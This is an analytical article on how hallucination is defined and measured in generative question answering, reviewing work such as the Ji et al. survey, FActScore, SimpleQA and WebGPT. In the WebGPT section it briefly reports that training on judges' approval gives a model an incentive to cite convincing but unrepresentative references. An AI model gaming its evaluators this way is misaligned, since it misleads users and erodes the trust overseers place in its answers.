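# Hallucination in generative question answering: world knowledge as the reference and the missing standard definition

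## Generative question answering and the vocabulary of hallucination

Generative question answering (GQA) is the task of answering a question in newly written text instead of copying the answer out of a passage. Chatbots do this, as do search engines that show a written answer above the list of links. Like other software that writes text, GQA systems sometimes produce fluent statements that are false or that nothing in their material supports, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) compared how the term is used across summarization, dialogue, translation and other writing tasks, and found no standard definition for question answering.

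### Copying an answer and writing one

The main alternative to GQA is extractive question answering. *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019) defines it as learning a function that takes a context and a question and returns the answer. The context is a sequence of words t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, and the answer must be an unbroken run of those words, from tᵢ to tᵢ₊ₖ. "Free answering", the paper's name for the generative task, puts no limit on the form of the answer.

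An invented passage reads, "The Kestrel Bridge opened in 1931. Engineers closed it in 1974, after inspectors found rust in the main cables." Asked why the bridge closed, an extractive system returns a piece of the passage, such as "inspectors found rust in the main cables". A generative system might write, "The bridge closed in 1974 because its main cables had rusted and could no longer carry traffic safely." A reader can understand the second answer without the passage, but the claim that the cables could no longer carry traffic safely is the system's addition. It is a sensible guess and may well be true, but it is not in the passage. An extractive system can pick the wrong words or repeat a mistake in the passage, but it cannot add information that the passage lacks.

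Researchers accept this risk because many questions have no answer that a system could copy from a passage. *A Generative Approach to Question Answering* (2017) called the assumption that the answer is always a stretch of the passage "very strict". The model in that paper could still copy names from the passage, so the extractive and generative approaches overlap in practice. Ji and colleagues point to everyday "why" and "how" questions, which need an explanation of some length. Long-form question answering is the branch of GQA that deals with them. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between such answers, defines a long-form answer as one that has several sentences and involves explanation and reasoning, where a single fact or calculation would not be enough.

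Xu, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Attention-guided Generative Models for Extractive Question Answering*, obtained both a generated and an extracted answer from one model. The model read 100 retrieved passages and wrote an answer. The researchers then used its attention weights, which indicate how strongly each output word draws on each input word, to extract a second answer from the passages. This answer started at the input word with the most attention when the model wrote the first word of its own answer, and ended at the one with the most attention when it wrote the last. The two answers did not always match. For one question, the model wrote "guitar-electric transmission", but the extracted answer was "turbo-electric transmission", which was correct.

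Xu and colleagues counted any generated answer that was not a span in the passages as a hallucination. The rate was 6.2% on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, and 11.2% on the trivia questions of TriviaQA. The rule is easy to apply but crude. When the researchers blanked out every such answer on TriviaQA questions whose passages contained a correct answer, the model's score fell from 79.42% to 76.28%. So for about 3% of these questions, the model's answer counted as a hallucination but matched the gold answer, the one the dataset treats as correct.

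### What the model receives

GQA research uses three settings, which differ in what the model has available when it writes. In the simplest, the model receives a passage along with the question, as in the bridge example.

In the second, the system searches a collection such as Wikipedia, or the web, and passes the documents it finds to the model together with the question. Ji and colleagues treat this as the normal form of GQA. They note that usually no single document holds the answer, and that the documents may repeat, complete or contradict one another. A search for the Kestrel Bridge could also return pages about a different bridge of the same name.

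In the third setting, closed-book, the model receives only the question and must answer from parametric knowledge, meaning what it can state from its trained weights without a document. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) describes closed-book tests on existing datasets, including SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset whose questions normally come with a Wikipedia passage. The experimenters withheld the passages. The same question can therefore appear in any of the three settings. A model that receives documents can still draw on its parametric knowledge when it answers.

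A model that does well when answering from a given document may not do well when answering without one, and the reverse is also true. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested these settings separately, with different questions for each. On long answers based on a given document, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% and Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%. On closed-book questions the order reversed, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 63.2% and Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4%. Claude 4.5 Opus scored higher than Grok 4 with a document (62.1% against 54.7%) but lower without one (30.6% against 58.6%). These scores measure accuracy, which an unanswered question lowers just as a wrong answer does, so a low closed-book score does not necessarily mean that a model invented many answers.

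### Hallucination, faithfulness and factuality

For text generation in general, Ji and colleagues define hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". They explain the term by analogy with psychology, where a hallucination is an unreal perception that feels real. Hallucinated text similarly seems to be based on the source material and is hard to spot at first glance.

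They then divide hallucinations into two types. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the source. An *extrinsic* hallucination is neither supported nor contradicted by the source. Their summarization example uses a short passage from around 2020. It states that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, "five years after the initial outbreak in 2014", and that a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready in the year of writing, although clinical trials have begun. The summary sentence "The first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2021" is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the passage. A summary that mentions clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine in China contains an extrinsic hallucination because the passage doesn't include the location of the trials.

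The passage and the sentence about China come from *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021), where they illustrate a list of error types. No summarization system produced them, but they are still useful because anyone can check them against the facts as well as against the passage. Science News reported the FDA's approval of its first Ebola vaccine in December 2019, so "2021" contradicts both the passage and the facts. The sentence about China was true, since *Potential of Immune-Related Therapy in COVID-19* dates the country's first trial of a COVID-19 vaccine to March 16, 2020. The passage also contains an error if "initial outbreak" refers to Ebola in general and not to the West African epidemic, because *Ebola* (2014), a British government guidance page, dates the emergence of the virus to 1976.

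| Statement in a summary | Checked against the passage | Checked against the facts |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 | Supported | True |
| The first Ebola vaccine gained approval in 2021 | Contradicted (intrinsic) | False |
| China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine | Neither (extrinsic) | True |
| The initial Ebola outbreak came in 2014 | Supported | False |
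| The initial Ebola outbreak came in 1976 | Contradicted (intrinsic) | True |

The middle column of the table concerns *faithfulness*, or whether a text agrees with the documents the model received. The right-hand column concerns *factuality*, or whether the text agrees with world knowledge, meaning what is true, or accepted as true, about the world. The last two rows show that a text can have either property without the other.

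Researchers have not always distinguished faithfulness from factuality. Pagnoni and colleagues, for instance, treat the article being summarized as the "world", which makes factuality the same as faithfulness. Ji and colleagues prefer to keep the distinction, which they take from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). More recently, *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) makes the distinction explicit with the terms "source faithfulness" and "world factuality".

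Since an extrinsic hallucination can be true, it is not necessarily a fault. Maynez and colleagues argued that a summary may draw on background knowledge if the result is factual. But when they had annotators assess summaries of 500 BBC articles, more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. The summarization systems in that study date from 2020 or earlier, so the figure is weak evidence about current models.

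### The survey's statement on question answering

Ji and colleagues discuss GQA in two places. In section 2.2, which compares tasks, they write that the study of hallucination in GQA "is at its early stage" and that there is "no standard definition or categorization of hallucination yet". They add, with a single citation, that the literature mainly focuses on intrinsic hallucination "where the source is the world knowledge". Given their definition of "intrinsic", this means that researchers had mostly looked for answers that contradict facts about the world.

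The remark distinguishes GQA from related tasks. In summarization, according to the same section, the source is the text to be summarized. In data-to-text generation it is a table or other data, and in dialogue it is the earlier conversation, sometimes with a few sentences of background knowledge. The model receives all of these sources as input. World knowledge is not an input in that sense, so nobody can place it beside the answer and compare the two.

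In section 9.1, Ji and colleagues repeat that GQA has no standard definition of hallucination and call the task "challenging yet under-explored". Almost all researchers asked people to rate answers, and Ji and colleagues consider the ratings for factual correctness a measure of hallucination. They also mention a more specific definition from one recent paper, "semantic drift", which is the movement of an answer away from the correct one as the model writes it. Section 9.1 does not mention world knowledge. Its two worked examples use Wikipedia pages as the source, and one is extrinsic. The section is therefore not perfectly consistent with the statement in 2.2, which is best read as a rough description of most of the work.

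### Three meanings of "source"

Part of the difficulty is that researchers use "source" for three things: where an answer came from, what a judge checks it against, and what caused an error in it.

Maynez and colleagues sort hallucinations "by the information source". A hallucination is intrinsic if the model built it from material in the document, and extrinsic if the model ignored the document. Ji and colleagues kept the two labels but called a hallucination intrinsic only if it contradicts the source, so an example can change type. One article in the earlier study was about the Conservative candidate for mayor of London and named Sadiq Khan as the likely Labour rival. A system's summary of it contained the phrase "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Maynez and colleagues call this intrinsic because Khan and the office of mayor both occur in the article. They also note that the article does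 not confirm whether Khan was a former mayor. If it does not rule this out either, the phrase is extrinsic under the later definition.

The third meaning, the cause of an error, appears in section 9.3 of the survey, where Ji and colleagues write that hallucination in GQA "might come from two sources": a retriever that fetches irrelevant documents, and the model that writes the answer.

An example from Xu and colleagues shows how all three differ. When asked how many Cracker Barrel restaurants there are in the United States, the model answered 639, but the retrieved passage, from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, had 645. The training data contains the same question with the answer 639, which goes back to a 2017 copy. The number thus came from the training data, and the researchers believe the model made the error because it had memorized outdated information. They checked the answer against the 2018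 passage and called it a hallucination. Against the 2017 copy, 639 would have been correct. The verdict depends on the text used to check the answer, even though the answer's origin and the model's behavior stay the same.

A correct answer also does not show where it came from. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, gives the example of two systems that both score 0.60 with documents, but score 0.10 and 0.50 without them. The documents add 0.50 to the first system's score and only 0.10 to the second's, but a judge who saw only the final answers would rate the systems as equal. Xia therefore proposes testing each model with and without the evidence. This comparison measures the average effect of the documents, so it still cannot establish where an individual answer came from.

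Ji and colleagues write that in GQA "the source is the world knowledge". They use "source" to mean what a judge checks the answer against, for which a clearer word is *reference*. The reference may be a passage, a set of retrieved documents, the training data or the facts of the world, and the model may not have had access to it. For example, a system can write its answer entirely from retrieved documents while evaluators check that answer against world knowledge.

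## World knowledge as the reference for judging answers

Ji and colleagues name world knowledge as the reference for GQA but do not argue for the choice. Their other remarks on the task supply the parts of an argument. The version below is a reconstruction, since the survey never puts those parts together:

1. A judge who calls an answer a hallucination must be comparing it with some reference.
2. A question does not contain its answer, whereas an article contains the material for its summary.
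3. The documents that a system retrieves may be absent, irrelevant or contradictory.
4. The person asking wants a true answer.

Judges should check answers against world knowledge. They need a reference because the survey generally defines hallucination as content unfaithful to a source. In section 9.3, Ji and colleagues contrast GQA with summarization, where the system receives source documents that normally relate to the text it has to write. They also call factually correct answers an essential goal of GQA, because a hallucinated answer misleads the user.

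Kees van Deemter, building partly on the survey's categories, reaches nearly the same conclusion in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024). Van Deemter argues that it is hard to say what input a system is expressing when it answers unrestricted questions, so a judge has to ask whether the answer is objectively true. Van Deemter adds that it is "optimistic to say the least" to think that such questions always have an objective answer.

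### Objections to the argument

Some researchers would deny that hallucination depends on a reference. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, describe a view on which hallucination is mainly a matter of confidence and happens when a model should abstain because it is unsure but answers anyway. On that view, a correct guess seems no better than a wrong one, and a judge would look at the model's uncertainty instead of the facts.

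But judging whether a model's confidence is justified requires knowing how often the model is right. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked models to answer SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. They compared these percentages with the share of answers that were correct and found that the models were consistently overconfident. This comparison requires gold answers, so it also depends on a reference. Still, the confidence view has the advantage that it can identify guesses that happen to be true, which checking against the facts cannot do.

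Liu and colleagues reply differently. They imagine a web-browsing agent whose internal picture of a page lacks the "Submit" button. The agent may rightly report that it is unsure how to continue, but it still cannot finish the task. This example shows that a system can judge its confidence well without being competent, but it does not show that hallucination needs a reference, so the point about gold answers is the better defense.

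The claim that a question does not contain its answer has exceptions. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a model is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A summarization researcher might call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who studies questions without a given passage might accept it as true. Van Deemter also allows that comparing output with input may work for some kinds of question answering. The argument therefore does not apply when the user supplies a passage and wants an answer based on it. It still covers closed-book answers and answers from documents that the system itself found.

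A critic could go further and treat everything that shaped the answer, including the training data, as the input. Van Deemter objects in a footnote that such an input would tend to contradict itself. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a judge who applied that logic to inconsistent training data would have to count every answer as supported.

The unreliability of retrieved documents is a weaker reason to judge answers against world knowledge than it seems, because documents can still serve as the reference. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a test in which the system must supply a passage P along with its statement s. The statement passes if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s". Suppose that P gives George Harrison's date of birth as February 25, 1943 and the release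 of his first solo album as November 1968. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out passes, although the reader has to work out the age. An answer based on an irrelevant passage fails because the passage doesn't support it. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging factuality and leave the quality of the passage to a separate measure.

That separate measure again uses world knowledge as the reference. If a web page gives the wrong opening year for the Kestrel Bridge, an answer that repeats the year passes the attribution test, and only someone who checks the page against another source will find the error. Closed-book systems supply no passage, so even the statement that Paris is the capital of France would fail the test. Attribution is valuable because it shows users where they can check a claim, but they have to look beyond the passage to find out whether the claim is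 true.

World knowledge can also serve as the reference for questions about fiction, because what a story says is a fact about the world. Someone who asks where Sherlock Holmes lives probably wants the address from the stories, which place him at 221B Baker Street. That answer is true as long as the reader understands it as a claim about the stories.

A more serious problem is inferring what "hallucination" means from what people want. A model that repeats an error from a retrieved page has misinformed the user, but it has not made anything up. For this reason, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) treats factuality and hallucination as separate concepts. Judging factuality requires an "external oracle", an outside authority on what is true, while judging hallucination requires only comparing the answer with the evidence the model was supposed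 to use.

A defender of the survey can reply that the user is misled in either case. That is a good reason to use world knowledge to measure how far people can rely on a system's answers, but a poor one when a developer wants to know whether to repair the retriever or the model that writes the answer, since both can produce the same false sentence. The reconstructed argument therefore supports using world knowledge to test answers more strongly than it supports using it to define hallucination.

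### What happens to the intrinsic and extrinsic categories

Van Deemter restates the survey's two types of hallucination in terms of logic. Let R be the reference and c a claim in the answer, and write R ⊨ c for "c follows from R". There are three possibilities if R is consistent:

- R ⊨ c: the reference supports the claim.
- R ⊨ ¬c: the reference contradicts the claim, which is an intrinsic hallucination.
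- Neither c nor ¬c follows from R: the claim is an extrinsic hallucination.

In van Deemter's example, the input describes a restaurant as Italian and cheap. Calling it an affordable Norwegian restaurant is an intrinsic hallucination, while calling it a vegetarian restaurant is an extrinsic one. The latter is extrinsic because the input contains nothing about meat.

If a complete record of the facts replaces the input as the reference, it includes the menu and so shows whether the restaurant is vegetarian. For any other claim with a settled truth value, either the claim or its negation likewise follows from the record. True additions, such as the sentence about Chinese vaccine trials in the earlier summarization example, therefore move from "extrinsic" to "supported", and false ones move to "intrinsic". Only claims whose truth is unknown or unsettled remain extrinsic.

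How many claims count as extrinsic depends on what "world knowledge" means. In *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Brunello (2026) defines it as what people commonly consider to be true. Suppose a system says that 4,212 people crossed the Kestrel Bridge on its opening day, but nobody counted them. A record of every fact, known or unknown, would include the correct number and show whether the claim is true. But judges can only use a record of what people know, which would not include the number, so the claim would be extrinsic.

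The survey says that the GQA literature "mainly focuses" on intrinsic hallucination. This statement may reflect the choice of world knowledge as the reference more than any special interest in contradictions. If researchers check answers against world knowledge, nearly every false answer they find will contradict the reference and so count as intrinsic.

### Stand-ins for world knowledge

No judge has a complete record of the facts. Liu and colleagues, who use a formal model of the reference world, accept that no such record exists when questions can be on any subject. Judges must use a limited source from a particular date, such as a saved copy of Wikipedia. The result measures whether answers agree with that source, which is a more modest aim than measuring whether they are true.

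Wikipedia omits many true statements on purpose. Under its verifiability policy, editors may not add a fact that no reliable source has published, even if they are sure of it. They may also agree to leave out a published fact because it does not improve the article. A claim's absence from Wikipedia is therefore weak evidence against it, unless an article on the subject would be expected to include it.

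In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) rejected the idea of a "single global truth" and asked only whether a chosen source supported each claim. They asked models for biographies, divided each biography into atomic claims (single statements that a judge can assess separately), and had annotators check the relevant ones against English Wikipedia. The annotators marked each of these claims as either supported or not supported, so claims that Wikipedia contradicted received the same label as claims it didn't mention.

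The researchers then examined 30 randomly chosen claims labeled "not supported", all from PerplexityAI, a system that searches the web before it answers. Thirteen of the claims conflicted with a specific sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven were what Min and colleagues call page-level contradictions, often because Wikipedia would have mentioned the fact if it were true. For example, PerplexityAI listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the films of the actress Julia Faye, but neither her page nor the film's mentions the other. It also wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities, which his page does not mention.

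By the survey's definitions both claims are extrinsic, since Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts them. Inferring that a claim is false because Wikipedia doesn't mention it is fairly reasonable for a film that was supposedly among an actress's notable ones, but much weaker for charitable donations, since plenty of actors make donations that no encyclopedia records. Three more of the 30 labels were mistakes by the annotators, typically because the information was not on the person's own page. For example, Wikipedia confirms that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul*, but on the newspaper's page. In one further case Wikipedia was inconsistent and wrong. The sample is small and comes from one system, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere, but it shows several ways in which a gap in the reference can lead annotators to count a claim as a model error.

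Gold answers are a second stand-in for world knowledge. For SimpleQA, one person wrote each question and answer with a link to a supporting web page, and another person answered the question independently. Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two answers matched. Wikipedia was still among the sources for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, and each gold answer covers only a single point.

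One SimpleQA question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The gold answer is Wout Weghorst. Wei and colleagues count a response as correct if it contains the gold answer and does not contradict it, and one of their examples of a correct response also gives the minutes in which Weghorst scored. The gold answer does not include the minutes, so graders cannot use it to check them. Min and colleagues would have marked the minutes as unsupported if Wikipedia lacked them, which would have counted against the model.

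A person with a search engine can fill many of these gaps, but makes different mistakes. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the SimpleQA questions. An automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong, but the researchers checked these by hand and found that 15 were right. Of the other 41, seven were incomplete and six contradicted the source the person had cited. The remaining 28 revealed problems in the dataset, and Wei and colleagues therefore estimate that about 3% of its questions are faulty. Some of these questions were ambiguous. For others, reputable websites disagreed, and a judge who finds both answers must still decide which to believe.

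### The Dow Jones and the Sadducee

Ji and colleagues give one example of each of their two types of hallucination in GQA, using Wikipedia pages as the source for both. The first question is "dow jones industrial average please?" The system answered that the Dow is an index of "30 major U.S. stock indexes", but according to Wikipedia, it is an index of 30 prominent companies listed on American stock exchanges. Ji and colleagues call this hallucination intrinsic because the answer contradicts the page.

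The answer contradicts the facts as well as the page, because the Dow tracks the share prices of companies, not the values of other indexes. It would therefore still count as "intrinsic" if judged against any other accurate reference that described the Dow.

The second question asks for the definition of a Sadducee. Part of the system's answer was that a Sadducee is "a person who acts in a deceitful or duplicitous manner", such as a politician who deceives people to gain power. Ji and colleagues could not verify this from the source documents and called it extrinsic. The Sadducees were in fact a Jewish group in Judea, active from the second century BCE until around the destruction of the Second Temple in 70 CE, and membership had nothing to do with being deceitful.

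As a statement about the historical group, the answer is false, and a judge who uses the world as the reference should call it intrinsic. The system might instead have been describing a figurative sense of the word. This is not absurd, since "Pharisee", the name of a rival group, has come to mean a hypocrite in English. Whether "Sadducee" has a similar sense depends on how English speakers use it, which a good dictionary would cover but an encyclopedia article about the group may well not. Either way, the claim does not stay extrinsic. If people use the word this way, the claim is incomplete as a definition but has some support, and if they don't, it is false.

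The extrinsic label therefore depends on the pages that Ji and colleagues consulted. Even against those pages the label is disputable, because a reader could think that their description of the Sadducees as a religious group rules out a definition based on deceit. The examples fit the survey's general definitions well enough, but they do not illustrate its statement that world knowledge is the source in GQA. If world knowledge were the source, both hallucinations would most likely be intrinsic, and the survey would have no example of an extrinsic one.

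### Four hard cases

Facts that change are the easiest of the difficult cases. General Electric left the Dow in 2018, so the statement that it belongs to the index was true in 2017 and false in 2019. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) distinguishes questions whose answers never change from slow-changing ones, whose answers typically last several years, and fast-changing ones, whose answers typically last a year or less. For the last two groups, the reference has to be the world at a given date. Rashkin and colleagues account for this by judging a statement together with a time. Their example is "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", which is true only from late 2016 onward.

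Once the date is fixed, an outdated answer contradicts the facts and is an intrinsic hallucination, even if it was correct when the model learned it. If the reference source is itself outdated, it can cause graders to accept outdated answers and reject current ones. Wei and colleagues avoid this problem in SimpleQA by excluding questions whose answers could change. For example, a question about a character's partner in *Grey's Anatomy* has to name the season. This makes SimpleQA easier to maintain, but it means the benchmark doesn't measure how models handle current affairs.

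Contested claims are harder to judge, partly because people contest claims for different reasons. Brunello mentions people who do not believe that anyone has been to the Moon, but the evidence settles that question. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) test common misconceptions with 817 questions and accept a claim only if it is literally true of the real world. A claim that is true only within a belief system, such as "Libras have friendly personalities", counts as false. Even with this rule, an outside checker disagreed with the researchers on seven of the 100 questions he or she saw, though they suspect that some of the disagreements were the checker's mistakes.

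In other cases, reliable sources disagree. Wei and colleagues found that Wikipedia and history.com give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. There is presumably a correct date, but a judge with only these two pages cannot tell which it is. An answer with either date is supported by one page and contradicted by the other, and neither of the survey's two categories covers that combination. The safest answer would give both dates and their sources, much as Wikipedia asks its editors to do when sources conflict. FActScore cannot handle such cases, because Min and colleagues assume that the source does not conflict with itself and that nobody could dispute whether it supports a claim. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, keeps both assumptions. Some claims, such as the judgments in a political essay, may have no correct answer even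 in principle.

World knowledge is most useful for judging answers to questions with a false premise. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who says that Freedonia is on the east coast, north of New York, and asks for its capital. Freedonia is a fictional country from the 1933 Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*. A judge who relied on the question alone would have no reason to object to an invented capital on the east coast, but one who knows that Freedonia is fictional can reject both the capital and the premise.

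Liu and colleagues' labels in this example are less convincing. In their scenario, the system has retrieved a document explaining that Freedonia is fictional and has no real capital, but it still answers that the capital is Freedstadt and that Freedonia has two million inhabitants. They label the capital claim false but the population claim unknown, on the grounds that the fictional country's population is unknown. But both the question and the answer present Freedonia as a real place. No real country called Freedonia has two million inhabitants on the American east coast, so the population claim seems as false as the other. The main difference is that the document mentions a capital but not a population, so a gap in the reference has again made a claim unverifiable.

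The last case is a question that nobody can answer, such as how many people crossed the Kestrel Bridge on its opening day when no one kept count. The correct response is that the number is unknown, and world knowledge supports that response. Lin and colleagues count "I don't know" as truthful for any question, including those with known answers. They acknowledge that a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by replying "No comment" every time, so they also measure how informative the answers are. SimpleQA contains no unanswerable questions, because every gold answer must have a supporting web page.

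If the system answers "4,212", the methods classify the answer differently. Ji and colleagues would call the figure an extrinsic hallucination, and Min and colleagues would mark it as unsupported. Under the definition that Liu and colleagues propose, it is not a hallucination, because they require a claim to be false and the truth of this one is unknown. This is awkward, because many people use the word for a precise figure given with no basis. Since no comparison with the facts can show that the figure is wrong, a judge who objects to it has to ask whether the system had any basis for giving it.

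## Semantic drift and factual correctness in the early studies

The survey's statement about world knowledge describes the research that existed in early 2022, when there were few enough studies to check each one. Most of the researchers reported "accuracy", "correctness" or "semantic drift", and few used the word "hallucination". Their models are long out of date, but Ji and colleagues based their description of the field on this work.

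### Answers built from a knowledge base

Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2015), in *Neural Generative Question Answering*, presented GENQA, a model that answers simple factual questions with the help of a knowledge base. The knowledge base contained about 11 million facts from three Chinese online encyclopedias, each in the form of a subject, a predicate and an object, such as (Yao Ming, height, 2.29m). GENQA finds facts whose subject appears in the question, scores how well each one matches, and writes an answer word by word. The probability of each word y is

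P(y) = P(z = 0) · P(y | language) + P(z = 1) · P(y | knowledge base)

where z is a switch between ordinary vocabulary (0) and the objects of the matching facts (1).

When asked who wrote *Gulliver's Travels*, GENQA answered, "The French writer, Swift." It took the name from the correct fact in the knowledge base but "French" from the ordinary vocabulary, and Swift was Irish. Today most researchers would call this a hallucination. Yin and colleagues called such wording "improper or incorrect from the knowledge-base point of view" and found it in roughly 8% of the answers they had counted as correct, so their accuracy score mainly measured whether the model had found the requested fact. The training data may have encouraged such additions, since one human answer in it gives Yao Ming's height as 2.29m and adds that he "is visible from space".

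The best version of GENQA answered 52% of the test questions correctly, compared with 19% for a model without access to the knowledge base. One of the latter model's wrong outputs was that the Spanish midfielder Xavi played for France. Yin and colleagues had kept the facts needed for the test out of the training data, which put the model without access at a disadvantage. They do not state what they checked the answers against, but this made little difference for GENQA because the knowledge base was both its input and the obvious stand-in for world knowledge.

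*Incorporating External Knowledge into Machine Reading for Generative Question Answering* (Bi, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduces KEAG, a model that separates the two. KEAG takes each word of its answer from one of four sources: the question, a passage, a general vocabulary, or ConceptNet, a database of common-sense facts. A passage may not contain enough information to answer a question. The paper gives the example of a news report that officials had confirmed Barack Obama's birth in Hawaii. To conclude that he was born in the United States, a reader also has to know that Hawaii is a US state.

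KEAG answered the question "What's psychopathy?" with "Psychopathy is a personality disorder." It took "psychopathy" from the question, "disorder" from the passage, "personality" from ConceptNet and the remaining words from the vocabulary. A judge who used only the passage as the reference could call a correct addition from ConceptNet an extrinsic hallucination and give the model a lower score, even though its designers intended it to make such additions.

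Bi and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate the correctness of answers to 100 questions on a scale from 1 to 5. KEAG averaged 4.03 and the best competing model 3.81. The researchers do not say whether the crowdworkers saw the passage, looked the answers up or relied on what they already knew. The average ratings also do not show whether answers lost points for being false or for being incomplete.

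### How REAG tries to prevent semantic drift

The term "semantic drift" comes from Li, Bi and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Semantic Drift in Generative Question Answering with Auxiliary Extraction*. They worked with MS MARCO, a dataset of questions typed into Bing, with web passages and human-written answers. They observed that generative models often produce answers "semantically drifting away from the given passage and question". They also describe the problem as drifting away from a correct answer during generation.

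Li and colleagues open with the question of whether a gameplay programmer needs math skills. According to the passage, programming depends more on solving problems and thinking logically than on a love of math, and many programmers know little about math. The gold answer is no. PALM, an earlier model they used as their baseline, answered, "yes, gameplay programmer is a math buff."

Their own model, REAG (Rationale-Enriched Answer Generator), is PALM with an additional training task. While learning to write answers, it also learns to mark the part of the passage that supports the answer:

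1. For each training question, the researchers find the continuous stretch of the passage that shares the most wording with the gold answer. They call this stretch the rationale.
2. The encoder, the part of the model that reads the question and passage, estimates for each word the probability that it belongs to the rationale.
3. The decoder, the part that writes the answer, draws on the encoder's internal representation of the text. Because of the extra task, this representation also carries information about which words are relevant.
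4. Training minimizes the combined loss L = L_GEN + βL_RE. L_GEN is the penalty for errors in predicting the answer, and L_RE is the penalty for errors in marking the rationale. The weight β falls steadily, so that the model concentrates more on finding evidence early in training and more on writing later.

One of the test questions is "can a child get a flu vaccine under 6 months?" The passage begins "Yes | No Thank you!", which looks like leftover text from buttons on a web page. It continues, "Flu shots are not made for children under the age of 6 months." PALM answered that a child under six months can get the vaccine. Li and colleagues think the stray "Yes" caused the error. REAG marked the sentence about flu shots as the rationale and answered no, which matches the gold answer.

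PALM's answer contradicts the passage and is also false, since flu vaccines are not approved for babies that young. The example therefore cannot show which of the two references Li and colleagues had in mind. The next sentence of the passage claims that flu shots "don't even work for children under the age of 2", although trials have found that they prevent a good share of cases in children between six months and three years old. A model that repeated the passage's claim would have misinformed a parent without drifting from the passage.

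The gold answer in the gameplay example is also open to doubt. Programming the movement of objects in a game often requires geometry and algebra, so many people in the industry would disagree with that answer. PALM's "yes" departs from the passage but may be closer to the truth than the gold answer.

To measure drift, Li and colleagues randomly selected 100 questions and had people judge whether the answers had drifted. They use "semantic accuracy" for the share of answers that had not. REAG scored 84.33% and PALM 81.67%, a difference of fewer than three answers in 100. One judgment per answer would have given whole percentages. The scores would fit three judgments per answer (253 and 245 out of 300), but the researchers don't give the number of judges.

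This is weak evidence that REAG reduces drift. With only 100 questions, either score could easily change by three or four points if the researchers drew a different sample. They also make the gain look larger than it is by reporting it as 3.26%, the increase relative to PALM's score. They contrast this with a 1.1% gain on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording, but that figure is a difference in points. In points, the two gains are 2.66 and 1.1.

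### What WebGPT means by hallucination

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, did use the word "hallucination". They trained GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of the time, to answer questions by browsing the web. The model could search with Bing, follow links and save quotations from pages. It then wrote its answer from the question and the saved quotations, which it cited as references.

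Nakano and colleagues divide false statements into two categories by cause. The training objective rewards *imitative* falsehoods, such as common misconceptions that a model learns to reproduce from human text, so more data and computing power would not remove them. *Non-imitative* falsehoods occur when the model fails to achieve its training objective. They include most hallucinations, which the researchers define as statements that are "false, but look plausible at a glance".

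Nakano and colleagues count a statement as a hallucination only if it is false, so their definition uses world knowledge as the reference. They cite the summarization study by Maynez and colleagues for this definition, but that study also counted true additions as hallucinations. If WebGPT added a correct date that none of its quotations contained, the date would be a hallucination under the earlier definition but not under Nakano and colleagues'.

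However, the people who compared answers during training, and later compared WebGPT's answers with human ones in the main evaluation, did not have to research the facts, because Nakano and colleagues thought this would be too difficult and subjective. They were asked instead to judge whether each claim was "supported", meaning that a reliable reference backed it up or that it was common knowledge. The correct date from the previous paragraph would probably fail this test, while a false claim from a web page that looked reliable would pass.

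The researchers recognized the second problem, warning that their procedure gives a model an incentive to choose references that judges will find convincing, even if these do not represent the evidence fairly. In one failure they report, WebGPT answered that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought", an error they attribute to an unreliable page.

In a separate comparison of WebGPT's answers with popular answers from Reddit, Nakano and colleagues used world knowledge as the reference. They removed WebGPT's citations, hired new judges and told them to use a search engine to check any claim that was not obvious to them. They warned the judges that answers might contain "subtly incorrect or fabricated information", but told them to accept anything that had been accurate at some point in the previous ten years, so Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden were all acceptable answers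 to the question of who is president.

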